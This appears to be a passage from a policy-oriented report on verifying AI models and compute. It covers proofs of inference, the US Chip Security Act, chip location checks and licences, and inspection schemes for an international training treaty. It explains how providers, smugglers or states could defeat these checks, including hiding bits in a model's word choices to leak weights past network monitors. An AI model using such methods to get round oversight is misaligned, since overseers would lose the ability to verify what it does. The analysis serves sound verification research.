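In 2026, Gong, Liu and Li demonstrated what they call the Hollow-LLM attack, which Xia and colleagues describe. A provider advertises a large model and commits to weights of the right number and shape, but chooses them so that most of the calculation has no effect. In many networks, for example, a layer whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged, so a model with 100 layers could do the work of ten. Every proof is valid because the committed model did produce the answer, even though the customer paid for a large model and in effect received a small one.

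An ordinary proof of inference can also pass when the information attached to it is wrong. Liao and colleagues tried six kinds of swap in this information, such as changing which request the proof belonged to, and the proof passed each time. A dishonest provider could therefore answer one customer with the proof from another customer's question. Their own system ties the proof to the request, the model and the settings, and it rejected all six swaps. But its proof does not cover the first step, in which software turns the text into numbers.

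Faulty software is another risk. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified, the proof did not depend on the values of the weights, so it still passed after the researchers altered them. An auditor who relies on a proof needs someone to have checked the verification program.

Like a published hash, a proof does not show that the committed model is the one in use elsewhere. Scaramuzza and colleagues open their paper with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only during tests, but acknowledge that their own framework allows the same deception. A bank could prevent this by giving every applicant a proof or by running the model in an enclave.

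A developer can prove that it trained a model on a committed set of files even if those files are mislabelled, stolen or chosen to mislead. It could also train on forbidden material first, commit to the result as its "starting model", and then prove that the final stage of training used only permitted data.

A valid proof doesn't guarantee that an answer is right or a model is safe. Allen and colleagues give the example of a passenger who wants a self-driving car to stop at stop signs. A proof can show that the car's program processed the camera images and produced the command to drive on, but only testing can show whether the program recognises stop signs.

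A developer could combine the two by proving that the model with a certain hash achieved a certain score on a safety test. This would be useful because it ties the score to a specific model without an enclave. The proof would hide the weights from the evaluator, but the developer has to run the model to make the proof and would therefore see the evaluator's questions. This makes such proofs a poor replacement for the enclave in the Gemini test.

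In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models after their release, including ways of verifying which model is running. He finds that companies already sell the basic technology for fifteen of them, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

### Cheaper checks and what they assume

A provider that can't afford to prove every answer can prove a sample. It first commits to all its answers, and the auditor then picks at random which ones it must prove. If the provider cheats on 1% of its answers and the auditor picks 300, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in a thousand would add 7% to 10% to the computing bill.

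This assumes that the provider cheats often. A provider that cheats only once, when it matters, will almost certainly go undetected. The sample also has to be large enough. Scaramuzza and colleagues tried sampling at a rate of one in a thousand on streams of only 300 inputs. For one model, the average cost was lower than with no proofs at all, presumably because no inputs were selected.

A checker can avoid proofs by recomputing a sample of the work and comparing the results, but it needs the weights, which the provider wanted to keep secret. An enclave can do the rerun without revealing them to the checker. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later recomputes random blocks in trusted hardware. It made training 11% to 36% slower, and a model with 14 billion weights required at least 179 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training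 examples.

Recomputation also assumes that two honest runs give the same result, but they often don't. Chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, while adding the two 0.4s first and then the 100 gives 101. Engineers can force every machine to use the same order. Otherwise the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a cheater can pass off small changes as rounding errors.

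Some blockchain projects accept a result unless somebody disputes it within a challenge period of, say, a week. When two parties disagree, a referee has them compare their work at the halfway point, then at the halfway point of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a calculation of a billion steps, about 30 comparisons will find the first step on which they differ, and the referee recomputes only that step. The method works only if at least one honest party has the weights, repeats the whole calculation and objects in time. It suits payments for work on open models, but a patient can't wait a week for a diagnosis, and nobody outside a company with secret weights could challenge its results.

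Other methods hide the prompt from the provider, who then can't tell a real question from a test. Scaramuzza and colleagues' Priveri inserts test inputs at random positions and takes about 22 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. It relies on the parties running the model not colluding. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose lighter proofs because they consider the computation needed for full ones prohibitive. Enclaves still require the least extra computation, but their users must trust the chip.

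Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs are best for audits on demand, where there are few answers to prove and the evidence must convince someone who was not present, perhaps months later. That seems right, and since FlashProve it may hold for large language models as well as credit formulas. A regulator investigating one harmful answer could require the company to prove which model produced it, if the company had committed to the model and the answer before the complaint arrived.

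## The Chip Security Act and chips that prove where they are

American lawmakers want AI chips to prove what country they are in. This is simpler than proving what a computer did, as enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a company in Malaysia, for example, can buy them legally and then send them on to China. In March 2026 American prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send China AI chips worth $2.5 billion, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The chip maker may never find out about such a shipment, because a chip works equally well anywhere.

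The Chip Security Act would require some check that exported chips have not been diverted. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Bill Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports the bill.

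Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga drafted an unsuccessful amendment to do this in August 2025 and offered another in June 2026. By July, the Senate's version was expected to include the act and two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the best chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the equipment for making them.

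All three are in the House's final text, released on 8 December, which Congress is on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Support grew after lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, smuggled chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. As of 9 December, the House had not yet voted.

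### What exporters would have to do

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was short and gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require every advanced chip to have a location-verification mechanism before export. The version that Huizenga offered for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is much longer but requires less. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original with the committee's version and suspects that industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines.

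| | May 2025 | March 2026 (committee) | June 2026 (amendment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What they must verify | Where the chip is | Whether somebody has illegally diverted it | Whether somebody has illegally diverted it |
| Limit on the duty | Feasible techniques | As far as practicable, with feasible techniques | As far as Commerce's own report recommends, with feasible techniques |
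| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory within a year | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

Under the June terms, Commerce would have to report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and issue final ones within a year. If the president signed such a law in December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness.

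The June version covers only chips for data centres, and it does not apply inside the United States. It allows Commerce to choose among several methods and to vary them by country and by company:

- Somebody visits the buyer's data centre periodically and counts the chips.
- An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically attests that all the chips are accounted for. It must have kept continuous control of them.
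- The chip answers a signal from a "trusted landmark server", and the delay shows roughly how far away it is.
- The exporter uses any other method that Commerce accepts as convincing.

In the bill, an attestation is a statement by a company, unlike the chip-signed reports that evaluators check before they trust an enclave. It makes sense to rely on such a statement from a large American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad and would lose a great deal by lying, but one from a small reseller would provide very little assurance.

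Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the rule for site visits. If a smuggler knows when the inspectors are coming, he can borrow chips to fill the racks or move whatever he wants to hide. Nuclear inspectors address this by also making visits at random or at very short notice, and Commerce could require the same in its rules. But even surprise visits are slow and expensive, and a chip can leave the country the day after one, whereas a signal can be used to check every chip's location every hour.

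### Measuring distance with a clock

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that whoever sent it is nearby. Delay-based location uses this fact as follows.

1. A landmark server at a known address picks a random number, starts a clock and sends the number to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer recorded for that chip.
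4. The server multiplies half the elapsed time by the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The chip can't be farther away than the result.

If a signal travels at speed v and takes time t to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most vt/2 away. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. A round trip of 20 milliseconds allows 10 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 2,000 km if the signal went through fibre, or 3,000 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

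The larger figure is safer to use. Most internet traffic goes through fibre, but radio and laser links carry signals through the air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, and a smuggler with millions of dollars' worth of chips could afford to rent one.

Any extra delay makes the chip look farther away than it is. Suppose a chip is 400 km from the server, and the round trip through fibre takes 4 milliseconds. If routers and detours add 10 milliseconds and the chip takes 6 to sign, the server measures 20. This shows only that the chip is within 2,000 km, which may be too imprecise to be useful. Each additional millisecond adds 100 km to that radius, or 150 km under the more cautious assumption.

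A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is where it should be, but a slow one could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection. The server can reduce this problem by sending a hundred requests and keeping the fastest reply, because congestion only adds time.

How well this works depends on geography. A landmark server in Singapore could check chips in a data centre in Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory is the island of Hainan, just under 2,000 km away. A reply in 12 milliseconds would rule out Hainan because it puts the chip within 1,800 km of the server, and a chip in Johor should easily reply that fast. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hainan or even Hong Kong.

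Verifying a chip's location is much harder in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer a local server within one millisecond, including the time it takes to sign. The server could subtract a standard allowance for signing, but a cheat could exploit this. If the allowance is 5 milliseconds and the chip signs in 1, the chip can be 600 km farther away than the server calculates. Commerce would also need inspectors in places like this.

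### Why the key has to stay in the chip

The reply proves only that something holding the chip's key is near the server. If the owner could copy the key, he could put it on a cheap computer in Johor, which would answer every challenge on time while the chip itself worked in China.

Without the key he has no easy way to cheat. He could have the computer in Johor forward each challenge to the real chip, but that would add to the response time, which the server measures. Replaying old replies wouldn't work either, because the server picks a new random number for each challenge.

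The key is safest on the same piece of silicon that does the calculations, because a smuggler can unsolder a separate security chip from the circuit board and leave it in Malaysia. Chips that already sign attestation reports keep their key on that silicon, and software or firmware could use it for location checks without any change to the hardware. This is important because the June version does not tell Commerce to require physical changes.

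A smuggler, however, has physical access to the chip, which the 2025 attacks on secure enclaves required. If every chip has its own key, he must repeat at least some of the work for each one. But AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars apiece, enough to pay for a good deal of laboratory work.

He could also take the simpler option of disconnecting the chip from the internet so that it stops responding. Commerce could require the exporter to report this, then investigate the buyer and refuse it further chips, but the missing chip would still work. Location checks are therefore more useful against a reseller that wants to stay in business than against a shell company that places one large order and disappears.

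They also don't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet without moving any chips. The defence bill would separately require the Commerce Department to introduce a licence for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

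### Is it feasible, and is it a back door?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had been much less concerned in private. Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

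This is one side's memory of a private conversation, and Foster is promoting the bill, but it fits with what Nvidia has done. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could prevent smuggling. It probably couldn't, because using the software is voluntary and the customer may be the smuggler.

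Foster and the association may both be partly right. Making a chip sign a number and timing the reply is easy, but it is fair to call the method "untested" against someone who owns the chip and has a laboratory in which to try to fake the result. But the bill doesn't need a perfect system. At present a smuggler only has to arrange shipping and false paperwork, so even a check that he could beat with effort would make smuggling slower and more expensive.

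Nvidia publicly objects to the bill on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nothing in the June version of the bill directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders the chip's working, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from running outside a permitted area). This is weaker than a ban, and the same clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. A supporter quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* therefore overstates the bill's protections in replying to Nvidia that it explicitly forbids these things.

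The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could compromise the systems that use the chips. The risk is real, because any new code that answers messages from outside can contain bugs. But a program that signs a random number needs no access to the customer's data and no power to stop the chip, and it is small enough for outsiders to inspect. The bigger danger may be the list that the bill would let Commerce keep of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants this list to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty, but a hacker or a hostile army could also use it to find where America's allies keep their computing power.

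China has objected more strongly. In July 2025, two months after Huizenga introduced the bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. A year later Beijing condemned the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

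The suspicion is reasonable, although Beijing also has a commercial interest in voicing it, since it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. A buyer can't inspect billions of transistors for a hidden switch, and chip makers keep their lowest layers of code secret. Even a mild American law requiring chips to report on their owners makes Nvidia's denials harder to believe. The same distrust will matter for any treaty that depends on both countries trusting the same hardware.

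### Licences that run out

Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If chips could not run without a licence, unplugging them would no longer help smugglers. Researchers had already proposed licences that expire.

1. The manufacturer builds the public key of a licensing authority into the chip, along with a counter of how much work the chip may still do.
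2. When the counter runs low, the chip produces a signed request containing its identity and a new random number.
3. The authority checks that the chip is where it should be, by a location signal or an inspection, and signs a message that grants, say, another 90 days of work.
4. The chip checks the signature and the random number, then tops up its counter. If no valid message arrives, it stops or slows down when the counter reaches zero.

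The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip counts the work it does instead of checking the date, because the owner could set its clock back. The chip also has to reject older versions of its software, or the owner could install one from before the licence check existed. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because a technician can bring the message in on a memory stick. The scheme would therefore suit a bank or an army that keeps its machines offline.

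A smuggled chip would work only until its licence ran out. If licences lasted 90 days and were issued at different times, the average smuggled chip would have about 45 days left, or 2.5% of a five-year working life, so very few people would pay to smuggle one. Phones that a thief can't activate without the owner's password rely on the same principle.

Shorter licences leave smugglers less time but make honest customers more dependent on the authority. With 90-day licences, if everybody renews on the last day and the authority's computers fail for a week, about 8% of the chips stop. All of them can keep working through a 45-day outage if everybody renews after 45 days, but a smuggled chip then has 45 to 90 days left on its licence instead of 0 to 90.

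The parts needed for a licensing system already exist. Chips check signatures on their software, and Intel has sold server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Enforcing licences against a determined state is much harder, because it could buy a thousand chips, take them apart and look for a way around the counter. Ansari's 2026 taxonomy found the same weakness in every method it rated. An attack that works through software would be worse than one that requires a laboratory, because the first person to find it could publish it, and others could then bypass the licence on every chip of that type.

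### A second processor that checks the work

A licence gives permission to compute but doesn't limit what the owner computes. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. It places a small second processor next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. The second processor checks the instructions and data going in and out against a set of rules and blocks anything that breaks them.

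Suppose a rule forbids using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without a regulator's signed approval. Each chip's second processor counts the operations the chip performs and signs the count. The counts travel with the model as it moves between chips, so splitting the job doesn't hide its size. If 10,000 chips each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, they reach the limit after about 116 days and then stop until the approval arrives. The regulator learns only that the run has reached the limit, and nothing else about the model.

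Another rule could make the second processor run only models whose hashes are on a signed list of tested models. The hardware would enforce this on everyone, whereas users of the Cambridge audit system have to check for themselves that a model is on the list.

"Flexible" means that the parties can change the rules after the chip leaves the factory. This is useful because nobody knows which rules will make sense in five years. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations might soon be pointless if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer. But anyone who can change the rules can also make them worse, so the design needs a procedure for approving updates, such as signatures from several governments.

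The enclosure has to stop the owner from bypassing the second processor. Banks already protect their most important keys in boxes that are lined with fine wires and erase the keys if somebody drills through. An AI chip is harder to seal because it needs a lot of power and cooling, and fast connections to thousands of other chips. The second processor also has to distinguish training from ordinary use, but both involve many of the same matrix multiplications, and a developer could disguise one as the other.

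Of the mechanisms described here, this is the furthest from use. Landmark servers could start with software on existing chips, and licences might need only new firmware on some of those chips. A full guarantee of this kind needs new hardware, which chip makers would have to design, test against attackers and mass-produce. Congress seems to be moving away from it. The 2025 bill would have required the Commerce Department to study ways of verifying what work a chip does and of changing how illegally acquired chips function, but the June version mentions neither.

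### Who holds the keys

The main objection to the stronger proposals is that a licensing authority that can stop a smuggler's chips can stop anybody's. A government could refuse renewals to an ally during a trade dispute, to a company whose owner had annoyed the president, or to a newspaper's hosting provider. It could do so quietly, by citing a technical fault in the application. Location checks would only let the government learn where the chips are.

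A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the system. If the authority could also cancel licences early, the thief could threaten to switch off a country's hospitals and power companies. Ordinary mistakes are more likely than either attack. In November 2026, Newsroom America reports, a Microsoft outage disrupted Outlook and Teams worldwide and sent traders back to phones and fax machines. If a faulty update to the licensing software stopped the chips, customers couldn't switch to another AI provider, because its chips would have stopped too.

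Splitting the key helps. Suppose five institutions each hold a share and a licence needs signatures from any three. If each has an independent 5% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, the chance that the thief gets at least three that year is about 0.1%. But political pressure isn't independent. If all five institutions are in the same country, or in countries that depend on it for their defence, one government may be able to direct them all. If they come from rival powers, any three can block a renewal, which is what the customer feared.

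The designers could limit the damage by making chips slow down instead of stopping, exempting hospitals, or letting customers renew a year in advance, but each of these measures would also help smugglers. A narrow rule that several independent parties must approve, with public code and a right of appeal, seems much safer than a general power to switch chips off. Congress has good reason to start with location checks, which do less but would be hard to use as a weapon.

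Fear of American control could also send buyers elsewhere. A Gulf state worried about losing its licences might choose Chinese chips, which would carry no American controls. Supporters expect the bill to attract buyers instead. The 2025 bill raised the possibility of larger and quicker shipments to countries whose chips could prove where they were, and companies that signed a letter backing it in June 2026 rejected the claim that it would hurt sales. The supporters are probably right about location checks, since a data centre in Malaysia loses little by answering a signal, but chips that depend on a licence Washington could cancel would be much harder to sell.

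The other difficulty is that hardware takes years to get from design to mass production. A key or signature method fixed in a chip's circuits is also hard to replace if somebody breaks it, which became a real concern in 2026. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips with no such mechanism. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, the older chips would still make up half the stock after one year and an eighth after three. An exporter could offer location software for chips it has already sold, and honest owners might install it, but smugglers would refuse. The chips already in China would therefore keep working under any of these schemes.

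## Checking an international agreement on AI training

Location checks would show where a rival's chips are, but not what they compute. States would need to check the computation as well if they agreed, for example, to put any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through agreed tests. No treaty of this kind is in force. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals for controlling advanced AI. Four set a strict limit on training, at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations.

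The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026 but did not come close to agreeing on such a limit. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

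The US Treasury secretary said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be very hard to check, whereas a channel for communicating about incidents doesn't require inspectors.

Chinese and Western researchers have kept working on the problem anyway. Less than a week after the Shenzhen meeting, a joint team published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the two countries could check each other's commitments. The paper says that some methods are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and help from governments and companies.

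### What inspectors must learn and what developers must hide

To enforce the 10²⁶ rule, each side has to learn how much computation went into the other's large models, whether those models took the tests, and whether the other side trained anything it didn't declare.

Besides the weights, each side would want to protect its training data and settings, which would help a rival build its own model. It would also want to hide any work the chips do for an army or an intelligence agency.

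Inspectors can learn little by walking around a data centre, because training a harmful model takes the same chips as training a useful one, and only the code and data differ. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges, which can make fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, material for a bomb.

### Hashes that chips record during training

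Shavit proposed the design from which much of the later work starts. It works as follows.

1. At random moments, built-in software pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy is one piece of the model. The owner stores the copy, and the chip stores its hash. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
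2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and full copies of the weights from regular intervals. The developer gives the inspectors hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the developer has to point to a training record that leads to those weights.
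4. The developer loads the record into a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the record matches its hashes, then picks some segments of the run at random. For each segment, it starts from the saved weights at the beginning, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the saved weights at the end.
5. If the segments pass, the cluster adds up the computation, runs any tests the treaty requires, and reports only the outcome.

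Because chips round numbers differently, the cluster accepts a segment if the distance between the two sets of weights, ‖W − W′‖, is below a small tolerance ε.

The method relies on how much information the weights contain. The part of a model stored on one chip may be a billion numbers, and the training settings and data determine them almost exactly. To hide a forbidden run, a developer would have to invent a record of a permitted run that produces the same numbers.

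Recomputing a sample of training segments takes far less computation than recomputing the whole run. If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. In general, if a fraction p is false, k checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This probability doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 300 checks work as well on a million segments as on ten thousand.

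Random checks are much less likely to catch a developer who needs only one false segment. The developer could record a short, innocent run and then a single jump to weights that came from a secret run. If the record has 100,000 segments, 300 random checks would hit that jump only 0.3% of the time. Inspectors could start with the segments that look most suspicious. The earlier research that Shavit built on offered a rule of thumb for choosing segments, but later papers found ways to fake records that passed its checks.

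### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors also have to find at least one chip that took part. Suppose a company owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and spends a month training a model 10²⁵ operations past the limit. At full speed, that takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the company's total. If each chip records its weights every ten days on average, a chip used in the training has a 95% chance of recording at least one incriminating hash that month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.7% chance of carrying evidence, and checking 62 chips gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding some.

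Smaller violations need more inspections because they involve fewer chips. Shavit estimated that catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, among ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million AI chips, which would roughly double the staff needed, though it would still be small for a treaty of this importance.

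The arithmetic is easier than making a training record hard to fake, a problem Shavit left open. The cheater knows the real record and may be willing to spend more on the fake than the original run cost.

He suggests making the developer commit to its settings and data before training starts. A cheating developer would then have to choose its false history before it knew which weights the chips would record. But this doesn't suit reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model generates much of its own training data during training. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a cheating developer never knows exactly which tests a false record must pass. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would avoid these problems, but it takes about a thousand times as much computing as the training.

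### Two blueprints from 2025

Two long reports in 2025 examined what a full system of checks would need. One, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), sorts possible agreements into five families and judges which of them states could check. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses.

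| Example of an agreement | Could states check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
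| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The rule on training belongs in the fifth row. Harack and colleagues compare controls inside the chips with equipment outside them. One scheme they consider workable within a few years is to install simple, single-purpose recording equipment in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where private computations can confirm what the equipment recorded. The separate data centre serves the same purpose as Shavit's trusted cluster, and the recording equipment means that inspectors don't have to rely on each chip's own records.

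*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it does | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Cryptography | The chip's supplier may be dishonest |
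| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | Physical devices and cryptography | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate the total computing, and reruns confirm the declared part | Physical measurement | The reruns need a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | People | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
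| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Each state spies on the other | People and surveillance | Third parties can't easily check the evidence |

Several mediocre layers of verification can add up to a good system. If three layers each have an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, at least one will catch it 78% of the time. But the layers aren't fully independent, because a government can weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by picking a small team of loyal engineers.

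The human layers could start soon, but the technical ones need research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on open problems such as building trusted clusters and detecting code written to evade a partial rerun.

The overhead is largely uncertain for both timetables. Pausing to record weights slows training, and reruns take computing power that could be used for something else. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%.

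Work on the analogue sensors has progressed since then. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while a chatbot service draws power less regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training that a developer hides inside a workload declared as inference. The strongest attack the researchers found still went undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model.

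A company would hesitate to nearly double the cost of its largest project, but a state that badly wanted the model might pay. A real training run also lasts for weeks, which should give the meter more chances to detect cheating. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a similar idea to the electric current that feeds the graphics chips.

### A recorder that neither side has to trust

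Most of these schemes need a processor that both rivals trust, but China and the United States would each worry that the other's chips contained a back door. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker could alter the material of a few transistors or swap a piece of silicon in the package, and no software update could fix either change.

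Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device to avoid this problem. It sits where the data centre's cables meet the outside world and handles everything that passes in or out. Each side supplies some of the device's equipment and can watch what the other's equipment sends.

1. The two sides generate random numbers together. Each commits to a number of its own, both reveal them, and the device combines them digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If one side picked 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. Neither can steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number.
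2. Data travel in small packets, and some parts of a packet, such as port numbers and padding, could hide a message. A filter overwrites these parts with the shared random numbers or with zeros. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no signal.
3. A processor that the inspectors trust hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to them, through a separate glass fibre.
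4. A splitter on that fibre gives the data centre's operator a copy of the light. The operator calculates the same hashes and confirms that the inspectors receive nothing else. Other splitters let the inspectors watch the operator's equipment.
5. The operator stores all the original traffic. Months later, the inspectors can pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The operator sends the prompts and answers to a secure cluster, which runs the declared model again and checks that the result has the same hash.

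A splitter has no software that could hide a back door, so both sides rely on the physics of light rather than each other's chips. The inspectors can check a random sample of the hashes instead of all of them. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks will detect it about 96% of the time.

A developer could still train a forbidden model inside the data centre, but this device makes the result hard to use, because the weights or the model's answers would have to leave through the monitored cables and would not match the declared work. If enough of the declared work is also verified, the chips had little time for anything else.

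### What the team built and what it estimated

Nobody has built the device. The team's Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,600 times as much. But the parts are familiar. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to record trades, and other researchers have built filters that work at 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

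Storage would be affordable. The team considered a data centre with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and assumed a wasteful format of 200 bytes per token. A year's traffic would fill about 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 large hard drives. These would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

The hashes could leak information if each one covered too little text. A model has a vocabulary of perhaps 200,000 tokens, so an inspector could hash every possible one-token message in advance and then look up the message behind each hash. Hashing a hundred packets together prevents this.

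Information can also leak in the other direction, through the model's own answers, and this is harder to detect. When two words are almost equally likely, a developer can choose between them to send a hidden bit, and inspectors can't easily tell the choice from a rounding difference. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape even after inspectors rerun the computation. At that rate, 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

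The obvious remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable, so that a rerun must match every word. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that does this for a large model, apparently with little loss of speed. An operator could still transmit data by faking hardware failures at chosen moments, but only about 1,000 bits a day, roughly one text message. That is far too little for a set of weights, but it might be enough for the answer to a valuable question.

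The design also doesn't restrict incoming data. A developer could disguise training material as ordinary prompts, and the device would record them without detecting their purpose. Radio signals, power lines or even heat could carry messages past the device, so somebody has to guard and inspect the building. The reruns also need a secure cluster, so the parties must still decide whose chips to trust, though only for one small site instead of every data centre. Cankaya and colleagues suggest surrounding that cluster with similar taps or imitating the original chips in software.

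### Chips that nobody declared

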